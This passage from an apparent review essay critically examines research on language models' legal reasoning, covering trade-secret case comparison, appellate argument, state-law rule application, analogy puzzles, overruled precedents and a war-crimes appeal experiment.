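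Each score is an AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random passage containing the factor above a random passage that lacks it. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For every factor in every model, the best layer scored at least 0.998.

But a word-count classifier that used only single words and adjacent pairs did almost as well. Several of the F19 passages contain the phrase "shared drive", and a program can learn to detect that phrase without learning why secrecy matters. The experiment therefore shows that a model's internal state distinguishes the passages, but not whether the model has anything like the legal concept. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge this and propose passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

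They also tried to locate each factor more precisely with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the middle layer, the best single feature for each factor gave an average AUC of about 0.95, and the best five gave 0.99. Five random features gave between 0.53 and 0.58.

In the smallest model, the same feature was the best indicator of both F16 (others could learn the information by taking the product apart) and F25 (the defendant actually did so). These facts are worded similarly, but F16 helps the defendant only a little, while F25 gives the defendant a legitimate source for the information. The other two models had separate features for F16 and F25. Zhang and Ashley did not suppress or amplify any feature to see whether the models' answers changed, so it is unclear whether the models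 use these features when they compare cases.

### A test with an answer key

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, presented in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave models the factors directly, so the models didn't have to identify them from the case texts. They also supplied CATO's factor hierarchy and their own rules for using it. Under these rules, a distinction is significant if one side can emphasize it and the other cannot downplay it.

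Suppose a plaintiff lost the precedent case because it had no security measures (F19). The new plaintiff had none either and waived confidentiality (F23), but the defendant knew that the information was confidential (F21). F23 is not a distinction, because it only makes the new plaintiff's case weaker than one that already failed. F21 is a distinction, and it supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality. The earlier plaintiff had nothing to support that concern, so F21 is a significant distinction.

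The researchers generated 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four factors in every case. A rule-based program computed the correct answers. The models had to list all distinctions in the first task, judge a single distinction in the second, and find all the significant ones in the third. The prompts included the definitions, a procedure to follow and a worked example, so the models did not need to know trade-secret law.

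Every model listed the distinctions perfectly. The five reasoning models scored between 65% and 92% when judging a single distinction, and between 11% and 34% when finding all the significant ones. The version of Qwen3 without reasoning scored 30% on the single distinction and got none of the 253 full sets right.

Zhang and colleagues examined a pair in which the defendant had won the precedent. The new plaintiff could show that the defendant's product was identical to its own (F18), and the earlier plaintiff could not. In the hierarchy, identical products support the issue that the defendant used the information, and through it the issue of improper means. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b identified no support for either issue in the precedent and classified F18 as significant. But the earlier plaintiff had evidence that the defendant used invasive techniques (F22), which strongly supports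 improper means by another route. The defendant can therefore downplay F18 by pointing out that the earlier plaintiff also had evidence of improper means and still lost.

The model misread the diagram, and its answer was wrong under the rules. A plaintiff's lawyer might still cite F18, because the plaintiff in the earlier case had no evidence that the defendant had used the information.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

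A model that is right 79% of the time on single questions will be right less often on four in a row, so some drop is expected between judging one distinction and finding all of them. Zhang and colleagues call the drop a collapse and take it as evidence of a basic limit in how the models reason. If a model's errors are independent, its chance of getting four right is 0.79⁴, or about 38%. Four is a reasonable number to try because the pair with F18 had four distinctions. The table compares this prediction with the actual scores, and the last column gives the number of independent judgments that would produce each score.

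| Model | One distinction correct | Predicted for four | Actual score for full set | Judgments needed to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 72% | 23.3% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 54% | 21.7% | 10 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 78.7% | 38% | 34.0% | 4 to 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 35% | 22.5% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 18% | 11.5% | 5 |

For Qwen3, compounded errors explain nearly the whole drop. They may also explain it for gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash, if a typical pair had five or six distinctions. They cannot explain it for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and even with eight in every pair, compounded errors would have lowered GPT-5's score only to about 52%.

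Something else must have lowered GPT-5's score. The researchers generated separate cases for each task, so the full sets may have contained harder distinctions. GPT-5 may also have consistently misread one rule. If the misreading affected a common kind of distinction, it would make most full sets wrong but few single answers, as long as few single questions involved that kind. Such a misreading is possible because the paper's definitions differ on how an opponent can downplay a distinction. In the prompt, the opponent finds alternative support in the other case. In an appendix, that support must come from the new case, even when the distinction itself is a factor of the new case.

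The single-distinction score is also hard to interpret. According to the method description, a model had to judge correctly both whether a side could emphasize the distinction and whether the opponent could downplay it. The printed prompt has only one true-or-false question, on whether the distinction is significant. If the models answered both parts, the predictions in the table are too low, because a model can get one part wrong and still be right about significance. GPT-5's shortfall would then be larger.

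The scoring gave no partial credit, so a model that named every significant distinction and one extra scored the same as a model that named none. The second mistake is worse for a lawyer, who can strike out a weak point in a minute but may lose the case by missing the decisive one. The scores therefore don't show whether GPT-5 was usually close to the right answer. With 253 pairs, a score of 23% is also uncertain by about five points either way, so the differences between GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b are too small to show which model is better.

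The paper's title refers to the finding that models spent more tokens, the word fragments they write while reasoning, on wrong answers than on right ones. GPT-5 used 45% more tokens on the single distinctions it got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, using slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both tasks. The simplest explanation for the pattern is that hard questions take longer and also produce more errors. Reasoning still helped, raising Qwen3 from 30% to 79% on single distinctions.

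Zhang and colleagues argue that artificial cases are a stricter test than real ones, because a model that seems to reason about a famous case may be adapting something it has read. That is a fair reason to use them, but combining factors at random also removes everything a lawyer would use to judge importance, so the task becomes keeping track of factors under stated rules. The researchers did not report how well lawyers do on the same task.

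The models tested date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the first GPT-6 models. Training has tended to improve models fastest on tasks with explicit rules and checkable answers, so the scores are probably out of date.

### Arguing from real judgments

*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2025) had AI systems write the reasoning section of real American appellate opinions. Annotators picked 50 opinions, kept the facts and background, turned the legal issue into a question and told the system which side to support. Most systems could search the web, and one retrieved precedents from a database of 6.7 million case documents. Lawyers and paralegals scored the results from 0 to 4 on whether the cited cases were relevant, whether the system correctly stated each cited rule's conditions, and whether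 the argument showed that those conditions were met.

The original opinions were online, so a system could simply find and paraphrase them. To prevent this, the annotators ranked the facts by their influence on the court's decision and deleted one. The system then had to argue for the same side without the deleted fact, the source case or the court's own line of argument. In a separate condition, it had to argue for the side that lost. GPT-4o Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes long reports, went through every condition:

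| Condition | Relevant citations | Conditions of the rule | Valid argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered case | 3.33 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| Most important fact deleted | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Second most important fact deleted | 3.06 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Least important fact deleted | 3.13 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| Arguing for the losing side | 2.42 | 2.17 | 2.25 |

The idea was that a system that understands a decision should need a new argument when a pivotal fact is deleted, and should be almost unaffected when a trivial one is. But deleting the least important fact lowered the validity score almost as much as deleting the most important one. This is likely because every deletion came with a ban on using the source case, which had been allowed before. The drop may therefore show how much the system had relied on the published opinion, and it reveals little about whether the system could identify the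 facts that mattered. The setup also didn't let the system answer that the side could not win without the missing fact, which might sometimes be the best legal advice.

The losing side is harder to argue for, but it usually has the weaker law, and Han and colleagues did not test human lawyers on the same assignment. The evidence is also thin. They describe 50 outputs for the losing side, but the published percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth, so the graders probably scored only about a dozen.

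Han and colleagues report that more than 60% of outputs contained invalid arguments. Most of the conditions involved altered cases, so this figure is not an error rate for ordinary use. On unaltered cases, 88% of GPT-4o Deep Research's outputs scored 3 or 4 for validity.

In *Visser v. Auto Alley, LLC*, OpenAI's o3 model argued at length about whether a judgment was enforceable but never addressed the fact that the parties had agreed to it. That fact decided the appeal, because courts do not hear appeals from agreed judgments without fraud or a similarly serious defect. Other common errors were circular reasoning, misstated facts, and legal propositions without supporting authority.

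Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on European Court of Human Rights judgments under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. In these cases, the court asks whether the state interfered with that freedom, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

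For each case, GPT-5.4 received about 5,000 words covering the facts and the relevant national law, and had to write an assessment and predict the outcome. It also received a list of the precedents the court had cited, without their text, so the study did not test whether it could find them. One prompt contained no guidance on method. Another gave the four steps as an expert had written them, and a third used steps that the model had drawn from the court's official guide.

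The model's predictions were right in 82% of cases without guidance and in 77% with either kind of guidance. The court had found a violation in 77% of the 22 cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would also have scored 77%, only one case behind the model without guidance. The state won only five cases, too few to show whether GPT-5.4 recognizes a justified restriction.

Three senior law students graded the reasoning by comparing it with the court's. Reasoning produced with the expert prompt scored highest for thoroughness, at 4.45 out of 5, against 3.95 without guidance. But thoroughness was no sign that a prediction was right, since correct and incorrect predictions had nearly the same average score, 4.27 and 4.20.

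In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, prison authorities withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court held that the restriction was proportionate. It accepted that these materials differ from published books and periodicals because a sender can hide messages in loose pages and staff cannot reasonably check large numbers of them. GPT-5.4 missed the importance of this difference. It also gave weight to a Turkish court's finding that the restriction was unlawful, although a higher Turkish court had overturned that finding. Raina and colleagues repeatedly found both kinds of error, reliance on national courts' rulings and shallow treatment of whether a restriction was necessary.

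Three other models also graded the assessments. Their scores agreed more with each other than with the students' average, with which they correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33. But the students had rated nearly everything 4 or 5, so there was little variation for the models to match. The comparison is a good reason to be careful with automated grading, though it doesn't show which graders were right.

### Declining to argue

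Sometimes no precedent is close enough to be useful, and a model should say so. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, a June 2025 workshop paper, Zhang, Gray and colleagues asked eight models to write HYPO's three-step argument from lists of factors. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracted the factors from each argument so that a program could compare them with the original lists.

Each of three tests used 30 sets of cases. In the ordinary test, and in another that swapped the order of the two precedents, the models scored above 90% for not inventing factors, but they often left out relevant ones. In the third test, the new case shared no factor with either precedent, and most models wrote an argument despite instructions to stop if this happened.

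Under the *a fortiori* rule, a precedent can require an outcome in a new case even if the two share no factors. In the paper's example, a plaintiff won the precedent despite having disclosed its information to the defendant and in a public forum, with no factors in its favor. In the new case, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant had used invasive techniques. This case is plainly stronger for the plaintiff, so the rule would require the plaintiff to win. The test cases had about twelve factors each, which makes such a situation very unlikely, so the instruction to stop was sensible for them.

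*Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) proposes a remedy in which several model agents work on an argument together and review it, aiming to use the facts better and to abstain when the argument is untenable.

The problem persists in newer models that work with real law. Judges often follow a citation with a short parenthetical statement of what the cited case held. CaseHOLD, a widely used test, removes that statement from a passage and offers five candidates, four of them from other cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) added a sixth option, that none of the candidates is correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, it also replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, making the sixth option the right answer.

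The six generative models (ordinary language models that write text) chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest error rate and GPT-4o-mini the highest, while Claude Haiku 5.5 was wrong in 81%. In one question, a court had refused to introduce a remedy that seemed fairer in hindsight. All six models picked a holding about claims and remedies that a party had not pursued in time. That holding also concerned remedies, but the court had cited the case it came from for something else, so the models' choice was a false analogy based on vocabulary.

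The models were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran the reasoning models on their lowest reasoning setting. More capable models might do better. The test also left out the text of the cited case, so a model could only judge whether a holding fitted the passage or rely on memory. The strongest models remembered a good deal, picking the right holding from the citation alone about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance.

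Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered questions. But it also refused to choose in 26% of the questions that did have a correct holding, while every generative model refused in fewer than 8%.

Combining the two types worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong holdings fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%. Unnecessary refusals, which would send a lawyer to look up a case that was already there, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. On these figures, the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary lookup, and for a lawyer who has to answer to a court, it does far more.

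### Pairing a model with a solver

The program that produced the answer key for the three tasks is correct on every pair of cases by definition. A natural design is therefore to have a language model read the documents and a conventional program compare the cases. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this design on invented credit card applications. Each past application, written in ordinary prose, had its own model agent, which decided whether the new application had the features of the old one and, if so, listed them. A formal procedure then combined the lists and computed the outcome.

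In the procedure, a past case counts only if the new one has all its factors, and a more specific case overrides a more general one with the opposite result. For example, a bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history, but approved another who had a limited history, insufficient income and a long employment record. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval doesn't count because the new applicant lacks two of its factors, so the procedure follows the rejection. Horty's account of precedent would let the bank decide either way, because the earlier rejection did not consider a good relationship. A solver can therefore give a definite answer even when the precedents allow either result.

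The combined system beat a single prompt containing all the cases only when the new application had many factors. This fits the results of the trade-secret tasks, where models could judge one difference but often failed to keep track of several. With few factors, dividing the work introduced errors and brought no benefit.

A solver can only be as accurate as the factors it receives. A model that reads each of eight factors correctly 95% of the time gets all eight right in 66% of cases, and one that reads each correctly 99% of the time does so in 92%. Brüninghaus and Ashley's IBP lost much of its accuracy in this way when software replaced the people who coded the factors.

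Other systems work from statutes, which already take the form of rules. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) introduces L4L, in which one agent acts for the prosecution and another for the defense. Each extracts facts and candidate statutes, a solver checks whether they are consistent with formal versions of the law, and a further agent writes the decision. L4L did better than language models alone at choosing statutes, reaching verdicts and setting sentences. *Neuro-Symbolic Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Contestable Legal Reasoning* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also combines agents with a formal model of argument, aiming to let users challenge the result.

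Formal rules do not capture everything that lawyers infer. *Know Your Limits* compares language models with a solver on whether contracts support given statements. A substantial share of the legally sound conclusions followed formally from the text only if someone added an assumption that the contract left unstated. Judgments depend on such assumptions too. In *Tergek*, the court relied on the practical point that prison staff cannot examine every loose page, and someone would have to give a solver that point before it could treat a photocopy differently from a book.

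## Common rules, rare rules and invented rules: the state-law experiment

A language model that answers a legal question correctly may have applied the rule or reproduced the outcome that usually goes with such facts in its training text. Most tests cannot separate the two, because the usual outcome is also the correct one. American states often answer the same legal question differently, which offers a way around this problem. Doyle and Tucker used those differences as a natural experiment in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

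They chose three areas of law: damages, noncompete agreements (an employee's promise not to join a competitor) and hearsay (a statement made outside court that one side offers to prove that the statement is true). For each area they wrote 8 to 12 simple fact patterns. In every question they told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, then gave it a rule and the facts. The rule was one that most states follow, one that few follow, or one that no state has. Because the question included the rule, the models did not have to remember it, only apply it to facts with a clear answer.

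### One accident under three rules

Contributory negligence shows how a minority rule works, although it is not one of the three areas in the experiment. Suppose a speeding driver hits a cyclist who was riding without lights. The cyclist's losses total $100,000, and the jury puts 90% of the blame on the driver and 10% on the cyclist.

| Rule | Who follows it | The cyclist recovers |
|---|---|---|
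| Comparative negligence: damages fall by the plaintiff's share of the blame | Most states | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence: a plaintiff who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing | A few states, including Alabama and North Carolina | $0 |
| Invented rule: damages fall by twice the plaintiff's share of the blame | No state | $80,000 |

Courts that keep contributory negligence recognize exceptions, such as when the driver had a last clear chance to avoid the collision, so a fair test question has to rule them out. Without those exceptions, the rule is the easiest of the three to apply because it needs no arithmetic. A model that answers $90,000 has done the arithmetic correctly but applied another state's rule.

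*Silicon Formalism* (2026) discusses a defamation case in which the plaintiff's reputation suffered in South Dakota, but the court applied the law of Nebraska, where both parties lived. Nebraska barred punitive damages, the extra sums that juries in most states can award to punish a defendant. A model that applied the common rule instead would have led the plaintiff to expect money that the court could not award.

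### Why the invented rules did not come last

Doyle and Tucker found that models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules, and in between on invented ones. A system that applied whatever rule it received would do equally well on all three, while one that relied only on familiarity would do worst on the invented rules, which never appear in its training text.

Interference from the more common rule would explain the result. A minority rule covers the same facts as the majority rule, in much the same words, but leads to a different outcome. Writers also tend to discuss the two together. A textbook passage on contributory negligence is likely to add that most states have abandoned it and now reduce the plaintiff's damages instead, so the phrase itself may steer a model toward $90,000. The invented rule also contradicts the majority rule, but no writer has discussed the two together,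 so the model must rely mostly on the question. This mechanism is conjecture. Doyle and Tucker conclude only that uncommon rules may suffer interference from the more common rules they contradict.

Wrong answers would be the best evidence of whether the majority rule interferes. If it does, a model that gets the cyclist's case wrong under contributory negligence should keep answering $90,000. If contributory negligence merely confuses the model, its wrong answers should vary. Hearsay questions can't provide this evidence, because a court either admits a statement or excludes it. Doyle and Tucker built the fact patterns so that each rule changes the outcome, but with only two possible outcomes, at least two of the three rules must agree. Wherever an invented rule agrees with the majority rule, a model that applied the majority rule instead would still be marked correct. This could put scores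 on invented rules between those on majority and minority rules, even if models applied invented rules no better than minority ones. The majority rule would still be interfering, but the apparent advantage of invented rules would disappear.

The experiment is also small, with 24 to 36 fact patterns in total. If each area had only one minority rule, the result depends on three rules, and awkward wording in one could noticeably lower the average.

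The number of states that follow a rule is only a rough guide to how much people have written about it. California is in the minority in banning nearly all noncompete agreements, but it is a very large state and lawyers everywhere know about its ban. *Place Matters* (2025), which compared how often models invent legal facts about different places, suggests that the amount of text about a law affects how often they do so, although the study had no access to the training data of the closed models it tested. Models may therefore make fewer mistakes about a famous minority rule than about an obscure one.

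In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) study puzzles about what other people know. They argue that "memorizing" and "reasoning" are too coarse as categories for newer models, which often match a task to a familiar template. In the cyclist's case, the template might be "both sides were at fault, so reduce the damages". A model using it can handle new names and amounts without having memorized any particular accident, but it gives the wrong answer in Alabama.

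This limits what the usual precautions against memorization can show. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) describes using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite test passages with fictitious case names and citations. This would stop a model from recognizing cases it had memorized, but it would not affect a model that relied on a template, because the facts and structure stayed the same. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, raise the related problem of contamination in tax law, where test material may also be in the training data.

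Doyle and Tucker conclude that benchmarks built on common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason. They favor testing with invented rules, because no training text can contain the answers and law schools test students the same way. But the models did better on invented rules than on minority rules, so a benchmark that used only invented rules would overstate how reliable a model is on the minority rules of real states.

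### The dispute over letter puzzles

Psychologists and computer scientists have argued over the same question outside law. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and students at the University of California, Los Angeles four kinds of analogy problem. In one, the string *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. Another used digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with an empty cell to fill in, which the researchers designed from scratch so that models could not have seen them. The other two used word pairs and short stories.

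GPT-3 did better than the average student on the letter strings and the digit matrices. Its odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times the students' on the letter strings and 1.9 times on the matrices when it had to write the answer itself. The best student, though, solved every matrix. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training on them.

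Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) disputed this, and Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested it by altering the puzzles. Some versions used a fictional alphabet. If *b* and *u* are exchanged, for example, *a u c d* changes to *a u c e*. Other versions moved up to twenty letters or replaced the letters with symbols. People who understand the original puzzle should also be able to solve the altered one, but a solver that depends on the familiar alphabet should fail.

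On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well on the strange alphabets as on the ordinary one, but the models did much worse on the strange ones. On harder problems, such as those that also reversed the string or mixed in irrelevant letters, both people and models did badly and the gap narrowed. With one such complication, people scored 36% and GPT-4 27%.

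GPT-4 showed a simpler weakness on the digit matrices. Webb and colleagues had always left the bottom-right cell empty. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols had almost no effect on either's accuracy.

The story problems are the closest to legal analogy, because the solver has to match causes and ignore surface details. In one, a mule finds some pears, suspects they are rotten, wants some to find out, and is disappointed that it cannot reach them. Two other stories are about a girl, Cindy, in a record shop. In the first, she suspects the records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, and cannot afford them. In the second, she wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. The first is the right match because it has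 the same causal structure as the mule's story. In the data from the original study, GPT-4 chose correctly in 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first, but in 11 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often resembled the source story sentence by sentence, so a solver could choose it without following the causes.

The original team, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that scrambled alphabets also test counting. To find the next letter, a solver must locate the current one in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at that. GPT-4 did much worse than people on these problems, but a version that could write and run code to find each letter's position did about as well.

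This is good evidence that counting was part of the problem, but the two versions differed in more than access to code. Ordinary GPT-4 was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, which could have helped by itself. The team also tested the version with code on only 120 problems. Lewis and Mitchell published their result on moving the gap in the digit matrices several months after this reply. Counting is a less obvious explanation for that result, because GPT-4 located the gap correctly in all nine positions when they asked it to.

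Results from newer models have largely settled the narrow question. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five recent models on the scrambled alphabet in November 2026, with 600 problems at each of two settings. In the harder setting, where the relevant letters are two places apart in the alphabet, the people in the 2024 study had scored 51.5%.

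| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.4 is nearly perfect, so scrambling the alphabet no longer defeats the strongest models. Weaker models still do badly on some tasks. In the harder setting, Qwen3.8-27B repaired a sequence with one wrong letter only 3% of the time, and Kimi-K3 48%. The same scrambled alphabet has been online since 2023, so it may have been in recent models' training data, but that would not explain why their scores differ so widely. Long and colleagues did not test moved gaps or stories.

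Success on letter puzzles does not reliably carry over to law. In July 2026, *Too Fast, Too Shallow* reported that 19 models asked to judge pieces of constitutional reasoning labelled fewer than 70% correctly over 196,000 evaluations, and that logically irrelevant features of the reasoning heavily influenced them. Unlike letter puzzles, which contain only the relation to be found, legal questions come with familiar phrases, sympathetic parties and a usual outcome.

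### Does the precedent still stand?

The same interference could arise after a court overrules a precedent such as *Roe v. Wade*, because older text still states the old rule. Retrieval can give the model the overruling decision, but the model then has to interpret it correctly and follow it instead of the older text.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognize when one case overrules another. They used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier decision, taken from a Congressional Research Service list. The models received the full text of the later case, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and answered three kinds of question. They had to name the overruled case, confirm that the later case had overruled the earlier one, and reject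 the impossible claim that the earlier case had overruled the later one.

| Model | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the impossible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The middle column probably understates what the models could find in the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right case for 173 opinions but confirmed the overruling for only 100, so it failed to confirm at least 73 overrulings that it could identify on its own. It answered "unknown" 131 times, a cautious answer that a lawyer could resolve by reading the opinion. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but denied the overruling 55 times, and a lawyer who believed it would risk citing an overruled case.

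The right-hand column is weak evidence of legal understanding. The question gave both years, so a model could reject the claim from the dates alone. When the models had to name a case themselves, they sometimes ignored the dates. One answered that *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled *Miles v. Graham* (1925). A more common mistake was to give an incomplete list. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions about evidence of a murder's effect on the victim's family, and a model that named only one got no credit.

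GPT-5 named the overruled case in 82% of opinions from 1954 onward, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before 1882. The researchers attribute the decline on older opinions to training text that is mostly modern. The earliest period has only 17 cases, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores varied much less, from 65% to 75%, so the decline may be partly specific to GPT-5. Old opinions also refer to other cases differently, which may contribute to the decline.

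This test was easier than a lawyer's task in one respect, because the model already had the overruling decision. A lawyer starts with the old case and has to find out whether any later court has undermined it. Lawyers do this with citators, which are commercial databases such as Shepard's and KeyCite whose editors record how later courts treated each decision. The editors also make mistakes, as Paul Hellyer documented in 2018.

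Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, used Hellyer's corrected labels to test whether language models could do the editors' work. In each of 239 items, a later decision cited an earlier one, and the model had to classify how the later decision treated it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the five broad categories (invalidated, criticized or questioned, limited or distinguished, conflict noted, and neutral), with 79.1%. GPT-5-mini led on the 16 or so finer labels that citators use, with 67.7%.

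These scores are less impressive than they look, because "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 citations, and a program that always gave it would have scored 65%. On the finer labels, a program that always answered "distinguished" would have scored 55%. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9 of the 30 cases in the most dangerous category, "invalidated." All the citations came from decisions that a citator had already marked as negative, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model would find a damaging decision among hundreds of harmless ones.

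Some of the errors come from the labels. In *In re Hatfield*, a court said an earlier rule produced unfair results and declined to follow it. The model's label was "criticized" and the answer key's was "not followed", which Demir and Canbaz accept is no more correct. In a more serious error, the model's answer was that a court had narrowed *Kail v. Heckler*, when the court had only corrected a party's overly broad reading of it.

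Demir and Canbaz also scored errors by severity, from one step for confusing neighbouring categories to four for calling an invalidated case neutral. This is more useful than plain accuracy, but it scores errors in either direction the same. A lawyer loses a good argument or does some extra reading if a model calls a sound case invalidated, but may mislead the court if it calls an invalidated case sound. The paper is also unclear about how much text the models had to read, since it says in one place that they received only the relevant paragraphs and in another that they received the full opinion.

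Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably read the opinions better. Neither study tested whether a model that correctly identifies an overruling then applies the new rule. If the state-law result carries over, a model could find the overruling decision and still apply the old rule.

### When no settled rule exists

Suppose an AI agent, running a routine task for a small business, deletes another company's records, and no court or statute has dealt with such an accident. A lawyer could compare the agent to an employee, in which case the business would be liable for the agent's carelessness even if the owner did nothing wrong. Under the rule for tools, the business would be liable only if someone used the agent carelessly. Under the rule for wild animals, it would be liable however careful it was. The facts alone do not determine which comparison is right.

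Doyle and Tucker tested an easier step, because their questions supplied the rule. Here the model has to choose one, and it has no majority rule for this kind of accident, only the majority rules for employees, tools and animals. A reasonable guess is that it will use whichever comparison writers have made most often, but how often a comparison is made is no reason for a court to adopt a rule.

The letter puzzles share this difficulty. After seeing *a b c d* become *a b c e*, a solver asked to change *i j k l* in the same way could replace the last letter with the next one, giving *i j k m*, or with *e*, giving *i j k e*. Both rules fit the example, and in a lawsuit the opposing lawyers would each argue for one. The researchers relied on their own intuition about which answer counts as correct. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors on the scrambled alphabet followed a valid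 alternative rule, as did 39% of people's errors in an earlier study.

The better results on invented rules are mildly encouraging for this situation. If a lawyer writes out a proposed rule for the deleted records, the model may apply it more reliably than it applies an established minority rule. That advantage might not last if one state adopted the rule and most others chose a different one, because text about the majority rule would accumulate and later models might give the majority's answer for the minority state.

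In Zhang and colleagues' test of significant distinctions, models judged single differences fairly well but rarely found the full set, which is a reason to keep the questions small. A lawyer can give the model the same facts several times, each time with a different candidate rule, and include one rule that no court would adopt. If the answer stays the same when the rule should have changed it, something other than the stated rule produced it. If the answer changes, the model can at least apply the rules, but the lawyer still has to argue for one of them.

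## Precedents put in front of a model: the appeal, choice-of-law and refund experiments

In the state-law experiment, models had to apply a rule they were given. Courts more often must decide how much weight to give an earlier decision. Researchers have tested models on this with a war-crimes appeal, reversing the precedent and keeping the rest of the case the same. With refund requests, they could also change the facts of the past cases separately from the outcomes.

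### A war-crimes appeal with either precedent

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that two legal scholars, Spamann and Klöhn, had prepared for an experiment with 31 American federal judges. The appeal is based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav army, who supported a Bosnian Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted Perišić in 2011 of aiding and abetting that army's crimes. The appeals chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his support at the crimes.

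Each judge had to decide whether to uphold or reverse the conviction of a renamed defendant. In half of the versions, the defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the other half, he was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The file also contained one of two real appeals chamber decisions. *Šainović* (2014) held that the prosecution need not prove specific direction, which supports upholding the conviction, and *Vasiljević* (2004) held that it must, which supports reversing it. Both decisions were persuasive rather than binding in the experiment, so a judge who respected precedent was still free to disagree with them.

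Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for GPT-4o to read in full, so it worked from summaries that it had written itself. Posner and Saran mostly report differences between the groups, from which these rates of upholding the conviction follow:

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
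|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

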